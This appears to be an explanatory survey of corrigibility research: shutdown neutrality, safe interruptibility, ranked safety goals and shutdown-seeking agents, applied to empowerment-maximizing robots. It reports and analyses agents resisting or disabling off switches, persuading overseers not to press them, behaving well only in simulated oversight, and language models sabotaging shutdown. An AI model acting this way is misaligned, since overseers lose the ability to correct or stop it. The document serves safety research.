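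With a few more conditions, Thornley's agent behaves as if it were certain that nothing it does can change when it will be shut down. It can therefore take an early shutdown into account in its plans and avoid starting projects it is unlikely to finish, unlike Armstrong's agent, which behaves as if it were certain it won't be shut down. Thornley's agent can also have accurate beliefs about the switch, because it can know that it is able to change the odds of shutdown without acting on that ability.

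### What equal lengths would mean for empowerment

Applying this rule to the ordinary empowerment score would not be enough, because even the possibility of a press lowers that score. The designer would have to compute empowerment separately for each possible shutdown time and treat that time as unaffected by the robot's actions. The 16-outcome robot would then have 4 bits of empowerment at each step before the shutdown, wherever it stood, and no reason to keep away from the person with the switch.

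If the spot beside the person offered a 17th outcome, the robot would go there even if the person was almost certain to switch it off. Thornley calls this kind of behaviour reckless. In his example, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and it will make another $100 later if it is still running. Stealing makes immediate shutdown 99% likely, so it brings in $3 on average, against $100 for honest work. The agent still steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more for any given shutdown time. Thornley replies that people can then switch it off and retrain it to dislike stealing. For an empowerment maximizer, this recklessness is partly an advantage, since it brings the robot within reach of the switch, but it also removes a reason to avoid actions that make people want to use the switch.

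The box in the path is still a problem. Removing it gives the robot an extra outcome at every possible length, so the robot removes it. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which the agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley calls this accidental resistance and recommends installing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. The agent also would not sacrifice anything to repair a broken switch, because a repair only makes an earlier shutdown more likely.

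Another exception arises if an agent resists shutdown and survives, because this may be evidence that it is powerful. In Thornley's example, the agent would expect ten paperclips instead of two after resisting successfully, so resisting is better if the shutdown comes late and the proof no longer applies. This exception matters more for an empowerment maximizer than for a paperclip maximizer, because evidence that it has more control than it thought is itself evidence of a higher score. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only feeble attempts, which rarely succeed. This is less reassuring if the agent is powerful enough for a feeble attempt to succeed.

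Thornley concedes that these agents can also gain by arranging in advance for the button to be pressed after bad news, or for resistance after good news. He argues that this would be rare, because the agent has to use resources to bind itself beforehand. *Towards shutdownable agents*, which reports the training experiments, acknowledges that the proposal guarantees nothing about successors. But the easiest way for an agent to build a helper is to copy itself, which would copy the preferences too, and it wouldn't spend extra resources to build a different kind of helper in secret.

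The proposal does handle the risk of falling down the stairs well. A fall is not a shutdown signal, so a future in which the robot lies broken until step 100 is as long as one in which it works until step 100. The robot can therefore prefer the working future and take care near the stairs.

### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Unlike the indifference term, Thornley's proposal comes with a training method. Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried it on simple agents in grid worlds, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). The agent plays the same small world many times in a row, and the more often it has chosen a particular game length, the smaller its reward for choosing that length again. It gets the most reward by mixing short and long games and collecting as many coins as it can in each.

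In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used this method, with series of 32 games, to train the neural-network agents that Thorstad criticizes. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 bit when the agent chooses each of two lengths equally often. On grids the agents had not seen before, conventionally trained agents scored 0 because they chose the same length practically every time. Agents trained with this method scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. An agent that chooses one of two lengths about 79% of the time scores 0.75.

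The new agents also collected 74% of the coins available at the game length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the conventional agents. The researchers had not expected this and suspect that random choices kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids. A high score doesn't rule out the lost performance Thorstad complained about, though, because an agent can play the short game half the time and still score perfectly. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

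The later experiments in *Towards shutdownable agents* are the most relevant to shutdown. The paper trains two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about short and long tasks with known scores. It then tests them on 500 questions of a new kind, in which the model could make shutdown more likely to come later. Doing so always raised the average score but lowered the score for every given length, as resisting does in the paperclip example.

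| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions where influencing was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models were not trained on questions like these, so the result supports Thornley's prediction that agents trained to have no preference between lengths will also not give anything up to change them. However, the theory predicts a zero probability of interfering. If a model that samples its answers has a 30% chance of interfering each time, it has a 97% chance of interfering at least once in ten independent opportunities. A model that always gives its most likely answer would interfere on about 1% of the questions or fewer.

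A further test showed how weak the tie is in practice. The trained Qwen was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown had no effect on the score, and favoured it when it raised the score at every length. The theory predicts this behaviour, and a robot would treat a box in its path the same way. Llama remained reluctant in both cases, which was safer but meant it had not learned the intended rule.

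In an earlier test by Cullen and colleagues, the smaller model Llama-3.2-3B could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. It did so 91% of the time after conventional training and 47% of the time after training with the new method, so an overseer could still hardly rely on it.

All of these experiments used ordinary rewards (coins or points), and nobody has trained an empowerment maximizer this way. Doing so would be harder, because the training reward divides the coins an agent collects by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. For empowerment, the designer would have to estimate the most control the robot could have had for every possible shutdown time. A rough estimate is enough in the coin experiments, since the agent only has to mix run lengths to some extent. But an estimate for empowerment would also have to exclude the threat of a button press.

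## Learning as if interruptions had not happened

Compensation changes how an agent values being stopped. A designer can instead change what the agent learns when people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, worked out under what conditions a learning agent can be interrupted many times and still learn the behaviour it would have learned without interruptions.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work now earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

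### An interruption as a forced action

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in the world. Their scheme has an initiation function *I*, which gives the probability that a state calls for an interruption, and an interruption policy π^INT, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. A number θ between 0 and 1 sets how reliably the agent complies. If π is the policy the agent would otherwise follow, its actual behaviour is

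$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for any *I* and π^INT, some schedule that raises θ to 1 still lets the agent learn to act optimally for a world without further interruptions. The strong version of the definition requires the shortfall from optimal behaviour to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the shortfall's average over time.

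A small example shows how an agent can learn to avoid interruption. In a hallway, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or go into a workshop for a reward of 1. In the workshop it can earn 1 at every step, but an interruption there forces it back to the hallway with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the workshop plan is worth 2 without interruptions, and the hallway plan is worth 1.8. If interruptions come at half the steps in the workshop, the value of the workshop plan falls to 1.6. An agent that counts the interruptions therefore stays in the hallway, where nobody interrupts it.

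### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of learning by trial and error. Both keep a table *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total discounted reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, which brings a reward *r* and a new state *s′*, they move the table entry toward a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

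Q-learning's target uses the best action in the new state, even if the agent is prevented from taking it, while Sarsa's target uses the action the agent takes next, which may be a forced one. In the workshop, the best action is always to stay, so Q-learning keeps the workshop plan's value at 2 however often people force the agent out. Sarsa includes the forced exits in its average and learns to stay in the hallway.

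Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense, but that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. During an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, can be repaired similarly.

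The proofs also limit how often interruptions may take effect. If a person stops the robot at a doorway every time, it never learns what is on the other side. So θ has to start below 1 and rise slowly, for example as 1 − *c*/√*n* or 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *n* is the number of visits to the state, *t* is the number of steps so far, and *c* is a constant of at most 1.

Because θ belongs to the agent, not the person, a value below 1 means that the agent ignores some button presses, which is an awkward property for an emergency stop. With *c* = 1, it ignores 10% of them in a state it has visited 100 times. Under the logarithmic schedule, it still ignores 7% after a million steps. A smaller *c* lowers these figures but slows exploration. The schedules allow for a person who presses at every opportunity, and El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized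 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, expect that θ could rise faster in practice.

### Fifty steps beside a person

An empowerment maximizer that isn't given a model of the world has to learn what its actions do. The simpler of two agents in *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) learns a table of outcomes and computes empowerment from it with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from recorded behaviour alone. With either method, the empowerment estimate depends on how the data represent interruptions.

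Suppose the floor robot tries each of its five actions ten times in a cell beside a person. On four of every ten tries, the person pauses the robot and it stays in place for that step. The designer then has 50 records, 20 of them from interrupted steps, and can treat those 20 in several ways.

| Treatment of the 20 interrupted steps | Records for each of the four moves | Records for staying put | Empowerment (bits) |
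|---|---|---|---|
| Kept under the action the robot chose | 10 (6 reach the next cell, 4 don't) | 10 | 1.20 |
| Removed | 6 | 6 | 2.32 |
| Relabelled as "stay put" | 6 | 26 | 2.32 |

If the designer keeps the records as they are, each move works only 60% of the time in the learned model. Mutual information is highest when the robot chooses each move about 24% of the time and stays put about 6% of the time. Its position then has 2.12 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.92 bits remain once the action is known, so its empowerment is 1.20 bits. In the other two versions, each action always leads to the same cell, so the robot's empowerment is the full 2.32 bits.

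The robot leaves the person for the 2-bit corner of the earlier example if it learns from the unaltered records, but stays if it learns from either corrected version. Correcting the records removes the low-empowerment area around people, at least where that area comes from the robot's experience.

Relabelling follows Orseau and Armstrong's idea most closely, since it treats the pause as if the robot had chosen to stand still. It works only if the robot could have chosen the forced behaviour itself. If the stop cuts the motors and the robot coasts for two metres, none of its five actions matches that movement, and the designer has to remove the record.

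The designer has to correct the data behind the score as well as choose a suitable learning rule such as Q-learning. The theorem assumes that interruptions don't change the reward for a given action in a given state. An empowerment maximizer's reward is the score, which comes from the model. If the model includes the pauses, a Q-learning agent receives 1.20 instead of 2.32 for a step beside the person and learns to keep away.

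Removing interrupted sequences can discard most of the data when the horizon is long. If the robot estimates five-step empowerment from recorded five-step sequences, and each step has a 40% chance of a pause, only 8% of the sequences are free of pauses, and these must cover 3,125 possible action sequences. Ji and colleagues note that one earlier method of estimating empowerment needs sufficient coverage of action sequences in high-empowerment regions. A robot could therefore run short of data in the places where people stop it most. Learning a one-step model and chaining its predictions would waste less data.

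### The tests in small grid worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a direct test of interruption. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, in an episode of at most 100 steps. Its route passes through a corridor cell that has a 50% chance of holding it until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but pressing it requires a longer route.

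The researchers trained two algorithms for a million steps with 20 random seeds each and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to use the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, ignored it, as the theory predicts, but only after the researchers changed its code to record the action the interruption imposed ("up") instead of the one the agent had chosen ("left"). This is the relabelling in the table above, and here too the learning rule was not enough without it.

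The layout also makes the test easier to pass. Rainbow avoids the button because reaching it requires a detour, and would presumably step on it if it lay on the shortest route.

Another test by Leike and colleagues shows the drawback of learning this way. An agent on its way to some gold can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, after which 90% of its actions are random. Rainbow drank the whisky, because Q-learning values the next state as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. The same program with Sarsa's update rule avoided it. They say Rainbow would also have learned to avoid it if its updates had covered three steps instead of one. But multi-step updates would probably also make interruptions affect what the agent learns.

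In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) repeated both tests with four algorithms on slightly easier versions of the grids. They trained each algorithm for 100 million steps, in 15 runs.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with its own choice of next action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the action really taken | Yes | No |
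| Evolution strategies (search for the policy with the most reward) | Yes | No |

No algorithm did well with both the supervisor's pauses and the whisky. Each one either takes account of changes to its actions or ignores them, and it can't tell from the data whether a change came from a pause or from whisky. Langlois and Everitt conclude that the designer has to decide which events count as changes to the agent's actions and which count as part of the world.

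Langlois and Everitt also built a test in which a supervisor first simulates the agent's policy and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. In all 100 runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning produced agents that tried to exploit it in both, and the supervisor caught them. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here, although it earns less reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

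*Enter the Matrix* (2017) instead moves the agent into a virtual copy of its world when somebody presses the button. The agent keeps acting and learning there while the real machine does what the person wants. In a simple test, an agent with an ordinary button learned to walk over and disable it, and earned 9,945 points. With the virtual world, the agent left the button alone and earned 9,967 points, the maximum possible. The method needs a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from the real world, which is easy to build for a grid but much harder for a warehouse.

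More recent papers use similar terms but address different questions. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) measures how an override of 10 or 20 steps disturbs a simulated drone flight. It compares flights with and without the override, in 500 matched pairs for each of four kinds of supervisor. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests whether web agents can adapt when a user changes the task halfway through. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), as its title indicates, is about agents learning to avoid interventions, which safe interruptibility aims to prevent. Learning to avoid them makes sense if an expert steps in only when the agent has made a mistake.

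None of these experiments used an empowerment objective. *AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions empowerment only as a possible penalty to limit an agent's side effects, and warns that minimizing empowerment directly could create perverse incentives. The argument for using corrected data in an empowerment maximizer is therefore based on the formula and on theorems about ordinary rewards.

### Overrated control

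The whisky problem is worse for an empowerment maximizer, because control is all it values. If 90% of the floor robot's actions are random, its chosen action takes effect only 28% of the time, including the times when the random action happens to match it, and its empowerment is 0.03 bits. If the designer relabels every record with the action the robot actually carried out, the model gives 2.32 bits, because each carried-out action still leads to the expected cell. The robot would then have no reason to avoid whatever had made its actions random.

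Removing records can cause the same error. The floor robot had an empowerment of 1.20 bits where its wheels slipped one time in five. If a person pauses the robot whenever it slips, and the designer deletes every step that ended in a pause, only the successful steps remain. The model then estimates 2.32 bits for the slippery floor, and the robot prefers to go there.

The short post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* describes a more general problem with deleting interrupted episodes. In its example, an agent chooses between actions worth γ/2 and γ/3. The action worth γ/3 sometimes leads to a state where people always interrupt the agent. When the designer deletes every episode that includes an interruption, only the good outcomes of that action remain in the data, so its estimated value doubles to 2γ/3. The agent then prefers that action, and people interrupt the agent more often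 than before.

Both errors arise because whether a record is deleted depends on how the action turned out. The designer can avoid this by deleting only the steps during which the stop was in force and keeping the step that prompted it. On the slippery floor, the slip then stays in the data and only the pause after it is deleted.

### Several learners at once

Interruptions can also affect agents that nobody interrupts. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because Adam fears a collision. Both cars get more reward for travelling fast, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, which leaves Adam afraid to brake even on snow.

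The researchers replace the original definition, which relies on an optimal policy, with a condition on single updates: given the current state, action and tables, the chance of any particular update must not depend on θ. Q-learners that see everyone's actions satisfy this. Q-learners that see only their own actions don't, even in a game with two players and two actions, where both earn 1 if their actions match. Suppose the second player currently favours action 1, explores at random with probability ε, and has to play action 1 when interrupted. The first player's action 0 then pays off with probability

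$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1 - \theta)$$

With ε = 0.1, the figure is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% at θ = 0.9. Because of another player's interruptions, the first player learns that action 0 is nearly worthless.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the condition holds again if every agent receives a signal when any of them is interrupted, and all of them drop that step from their data. For empowerment-maximizing robots, this would keep one robot from learning to treat its partner as an unreliable part of the world because the partner was sometimes paused. The proofs cover agents that store their values in tables. The researchers warn that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push it into.

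### What the agent can work out in advance

Correcting the data prevents a robot from learning about interruptions through its own experience, but it may know about them from other sources. The designers of the safety-stop simulation gave their robot a model of the stop in advance, so there was no interruption data to correct. A robot might also see people pause other robots, or notice that its clock has jumped ten steps. If it infers the 40% chance of a pause from such evidence and uses it in planning, its score beside the person drops back to 1.20 bits, and it again has a reason to avoid or disable the pause.

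Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the 2016 result complementary to their own for a similar reason. That result gives conditions under which switching an agent off doesn't disturb its learning, whereas they use the off-switch game to study when an agent following the best policy lets a person switch it off.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that a planning agent can be safely interruptible in the weak sense. They modify an idealized agent that considers every computable deterministic world and plans for the first one that fits its history. They offer the modified agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. It can plan and still ignore interruptions because its plans assume that it will carry out every action it chooses. No computer could run this agent, and a practical planner would need the same assumption built in. The assumption resembles the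 game companion's trust in the player.

The results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which a permanent off state makes impossible. A robot can't learn from its own final shutdown, because it records nothing afterwards, but a fleet that pools its records can learn from the shutdown of one member. The designer could delete those records too, but these theorems would no longer guarantee that the fleet learns as if the shutdown had not happened.

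Like compensation, corrected data give the robot no reason to protect the pause button, since the robot scores the same if the button is broken. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets a higher standard. Its definition of interruptibility requires that the agent cannot tamper with the means of stopping it, and it advises developers to build those means outside the agent's reasoning. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) likewise argues that a stop must rely on controls the agent can't disable.

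An agent that ignores interruptions doesn't prepare for them, and neither does a robot that trusts its overseer never to stop it. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people switch off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, and which should finish or secure its work beforehand. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

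## Putting the off switch above every other goal

An agent that learns from corrected data has no reason to keep its off switch working. A designer can give it a reason by making a working switch a goal in its own right and ranking that goal above all others. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) develops this idea in detail, with five ranked goals and proofs of how an agent that maximizes them would behave. The evidence is mathematical, since Nayebi trained no agent.

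### Five goals in order

Nayebi uses a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees everything and the agent can send the person messages. The agent can act at once (which disables the switch), propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. It scores points on five goals, from the most to the least important:

1. **Deference.** The agent gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
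2. **Access to the switch.** It loses up to 1 point if its move changes the probability that the switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if everything it tells the person is true and −1 otherwise. Silence counts as true.
4. **Low impact.** It loses up to 1 point for changing other things on a list, such as whether the power supply is intact.
5. **The ordinary task.** This is worth between −*B* and *B*.

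The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores. With weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order, the sum works like a strict ranking if

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

where *c* is the smallest side effect that the fourth goal can register.

With *B* = 4, *c* = 1 and weights of 24, 13, 12, 10 and 1, waiting instead of acting raises the deference score by two points, which is worth 48. By waiting, the agent could lose at most 24 on truthfulness, 10 on impact and 8 on the task, or 42 in total, so it waits. Telling the truth is worth 24 and could lose it at most 18 on impact and the task, while avoiding an impact is worth 10 and could lose it at most 8 on the task.

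The same arithmetic shows why the lowest goal needs a limit. If the task could be worth anywhere from −100 to 100, acting could gain up to 200 points, and the agent would stop waiting. If the task's value had no limit, no finite weights would be enough to keep the agent waiting. Empowerment is easy to limit because it is measured on a logarithmic scale, so an agent with a million distinguishable outcomes has only about 20 bits.

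### One round, and the effect of errors

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy always waits for the person's decision, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact as low as possible. It pursues the task only within those limits. The result holds even if the person is badly informed or irrational, because the agent is rewarded for the act of waiting, not for what it learns from the decision.

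The proof doesn't need the goal of preserving access to the switch, because in the one-round game the agent can disable the switch only by acting without approval, which the deference goal already prevents. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that could disable the switch while waiting for an answer.

Obedience also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who approves everything, including an action worth −2 when shutting down would have been worth −1. To rule this out, Nayebi borrows Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

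In practice the agent would have to learn its goals from data. Nayebi limits the probability of any violation in one round to

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\Big)\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

Here the Δs are the safety margins (6, 6 and 2 in the example), ε_ctrl is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and ε_model is the largest error in its learned total score. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every situation. The average error could be small even if the error is large in the rare case where somebody reaches for the switch.

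Larger weights help only to a limited extent, because they also magnify errors in the safety goals. If each learned goal can be off by 0.001, then with the weights above the total can be off by 0.06, and the formula allows a 20% chance of a violation even if the agent plans perfectly. Multiplying the four safety weights by a thousand lowers this only to about 6%. The remaining risk comes from errors in the safety goals, which widening the gap between the weights cannot remove.

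### Obedience over many rounds

In the game with many rounds, the agent can also create other agents, and a meter from 0 to 1 tracks how much control people have lost. Nayebi again limits the probability of violations, but each margin must now exceed

$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)$$

which is the most that one choice could change the agent's score in later rounds.

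Nayebi concludes in an appendix that suitable weights exist for discount factors γ up to one third. This limit seems too high, because the argument raises each weight separately, although the weights have to stay in order. The three higher safety weights are all larger than the low-impact weight, so ε₀ is more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight. The low-impact margin is at most equal to the low-impact weight, so the conditions can't all hold unless γ is below one ninth. With γ that low, the agent almost ignores anything two rounds away.

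For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. But a cap of *M* on each round's total reward also limits what the agent can gain from good behaviour in that round to 2*M*. Later rounds could still outweigh that gain whenever the discount factor γ is one half or more.

An agent that scores points for obedience can gain by staying on to collect them. Suppose a person is about to press the off switch, and the agent could permanently disable it with a single unapproved move. If the agent waits, it gets +1 now and nothing after the shutdown. If it disables the switch, it gets −1 now and +1 in every later round in which it waits for approval. Disobeying scores higher on deference whenever the discount factor γ is above two thirds. At γ = 0.9, disobeying totals 8 and waiting totals 1. Ranking deference strictly above every other goal wouldn't help, because the conflict is between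 deference now and deference later. A designer could avoid the problem by giving 0 for obedience and −1 for a violation, so that an obedient agent scores the same whether it is on or off.

The other guarantees for many rounds are also weak. The limit on violations divides the error in round *t* by γ*ᵗ* and adds up the results. With γ = 0.05 and the same error in each round, the total is 421 times that error over three rounds and about 168,000 times over five. Even without violations, the theorem allows a 99% chance that the control meter passes its halfway point within ten rounds. The guarantee that the person benefits requires every round to be worth the maximum, *B*, and even then allows no error.

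Nayebi assumes that the agent copies its five goals into any agent it creates, which makes the new agents safe too. If an attacker overwrites those goals, no general procedure can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this by showing that such a procedure would solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Overseers can test an agent by simulating it for a fixed number of steps, but the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated rate of violations is below a quarter.

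### How much weight the switch needs

If empowerment is the lowest priority of the agent with 16 outcomes, the agent still has up to 4 bits of it at stake per step, or up to 400 discounted bits over its whole future at γ = 0.99. In the hardest case, a person will press the switch immediately unless the agent disables it. The weight needed to keep the agent from disabling the switch depends on how the designer scores access.

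| How the agent scores access to the switch | Weight must exceed | What a press then costs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| One charge when it disables the switch | 400 | 400 |
| A reward for every step with a working switch, continuing after a press | 4 | 400 |
| The same reward, ending when the agent goes off | about 400 | about 40,000 |

A one-time penalty for cutting the wire has to outweigh all the future gains from cutting it, so a more patient agent needs a larger weight. At γ = 0.999, the weight must exceed 4,000. If the agent is instead rewarded at every step while the wire is intact, patience scales the reward and the gains equally, and any weight above 4 is enough. But if that reward ends at shutdown, the agent has a hundred times more to lose from a press than it would with empowerment alone. It won't cut the wire, because that would also end the reward, but it has a much stronger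 reason to find another way to stop the person from pressing the switch.

Another advantage of a continuing reward is that the agent gains by repairing a broken switch. Nayebi's formula discourages repairs because it penalizes any change in the probability that the switch works. An agent that repaired a broken switch would lose as many points as one that broke a working switch.

However, a continuing reward can make the agent seek its own shutdown. Suppose the switch has a 1% chance at each step of breaking permanently on its own, while pressing it secures the reward forever. With a weight of 5, the agent prefers to run, because its expected total is 651 points from running undisturbed and 500 from being off. With a weight of 10, the totals are about 903 and 1,000, so it prefers to be off. Under a strict ranking, any chance of a breakdown would make the agent try to get the switch pressed.

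### The case for a strict ranking

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that no finite weight is large enough. In their model, a person tells a robot whether to shut down, and the robot chooses whether to comply and what to do about its task. They assume that the value of complying doesn't depend on the task, so they can add it to the value of the task. The robot gets a bonus *K* for complying, and it always complies if *K* exceeds the most it could gain on its task by disobeying.

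If disobeying lets the robot finish *k* tasks, however, *K* has to exceed their total gain, and *k* has no limit. On ordinary utility scales, enough small gains eventually exceed any fixed amount (the "Archimedean" property). An infinite *K* fails too, because every option that complies is then worth infinity and the robot can't tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore keep two separate scores and compare options on their tasks only when they comply equally well.

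The argument holds only if the total can grow without limit. For the agent with 16 outcomes, 100 undiscounted steps add up to 400 bits and 1,000 steps to 4,000, so over enough steps the total outweighs the off switch at any fixed weight. With a discount factor below 1 and a cap on empowerment, the total is finite, so a finite weight is enough. A strict ranking is still more convenient, because the designer doesn't have to recalculate the weight whenever the agent discounts the future less or becomes more capable.

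Benavoli and colleagues also show why a robot may fail to learn such a ranking from examples. The robot has to prefer stopping when told to stop and carrying on when told to carry on. If the training data don't record what the person asked for, the robot learns whichever choice was more common and then always resists shutdown or always causes it. The researchers recommend building in the top layer and learning only the task, but leave open how to do this.

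Telling a model to put the off switch first is no substitute for building that ranking into its goals. In tests by Schlatter and colleagues, language models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence.

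A strict ranking also requires a setting where the machine can stop suddenly without causing harm. A robot that puts the shutdown command above everything else stops even while holding a heavy beam over somebody's head. Benavoli and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's autopilot, which people can safely turn off because a qualified pilot can take over. Where nobody can take over, the machine needs another way to reach a safe state, such as an arm that locks when the power fails.

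The law gives designers little guidance on stopping a system safely. Perez notes that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state", without specifying what counts as a safe state. Of the 40 AI governance instruments in Perez's survey, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains what a stop must preserve or when the system may start again.

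### A working switch and a persuaded person

An agent can keep its off switch working and still make sure that nobody presses it. Once Nayebi's agent has satisfied its four higher goals, it chooses among the remaining messages it could send by their effect on its lowest goal. If that goal is empowerment and staying on is worth 4 bits, the agent prefers a message that keeps the person from pressing the switch.

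Suppose the agent can truthfully report either that its battery is full or that its motor was smoking this morning. The person presses the switch 5% of the time after the battery report and 60% of the time after the smoke report. The agent's expected empowerment is 3.8 bits with the battery report and 1.6 bits with the smoke report, so it chooses the battery report. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can leave out crucial facts and relies on the low-impact goal to limit the harm. This works if only one message has the lowest possible impact, because the agent then has no choice left, but the lowest-impact option may be to say nothing.

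Benavoli and colleagues' model treats the person's instruction as given, so it doesn't address how the robot might influence that instruction. A robot could obey every command to stop and still talk people out of giving one.

"Access to the switch" is also hard to define. Nayebi counts the switch as working if a person's decision to stop the agent would stop it. This definition rules out cutting the switch's wire, but it allows a robot to keep away from anyone who might press the button, as the robot with the safety stop did. The control meter could cover such behaviour only if the designer had thought of it and assigned it a risk.

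### Agents that want to be switched off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) goes further and proposes making shutdown the agent's only final goal. The designer keeps the shutdown button out of the agent's reach and offers access to it in exchange for useful work. The barrier also works as a tripwire. For example, designers worried that the agent will learn to hack can lock the button in a safe that opens only if its codes are broken. An agent that learns to hack then opens the safe and switches itself off.

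They think this goal is easier to teach than human values, because a designer can reward the agent for pressing a button during training. An agent that has shut down also can't keep checking whether it met its goal, whereas one that has to make a thousand paperclips may count them again and again to be sure.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, gives the agent a second goal to pursue if it can't shut down, and places it inside two barriers with the shutdown button between them. The outer barrier is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability is enough to get through it. For example, visiting a certain public website could open the inner barrier, so an agent that gained free access to the web could shut down at once and would have no need to do anything else there.

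Empowerment could serve as the second goal, but both goals would lead the agent to seek control until it reached the button, because more control would improve its chance of getting there. Conitzer warns that a shutdown-seeking agent may gather power for as long as it can't shut itself down.

A designer could also make the agent favor shutdown by subtracting a constant from its empowerment. The agent with 16 outcomes has 4 bits of empowerment, so subtracting 5 gives it −1 at every step, and it prefers the off state if that state still scores 0. But if the agent can reach a hall with 64 outcomes, it scores +1 there, which is better than being off. The constant would have to exceed any level of empowerment the agent could reach.

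Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents because such agents would manipulate people into turning them off. An agent that draws pictures of animals, for example, might produce disturbing ones until somebody shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the designer can then start again with better incentives. One option is a slow shutdown, which leaves a misbehaving agent with too little computing power to do more harm but denies it the full shutdown it wanted. This answer is reasonable for disturbing pictures but much less so for an agent that can threaten something vital, because the damage may be done before the designer can start again.

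Conitzer adds that the agent might shut itself down by destroying its surroundings, or create other agents to make sure that it stays off. He gives an informal proof that the method prevents dangerous systems, but it needs four assumptions:

- Every dangerous ability comes with a weaker version that is enough to pass the inner barrier.
- People test systems in small steps, so that one with only the weaker version comes first.
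- That system shuts down immediately.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

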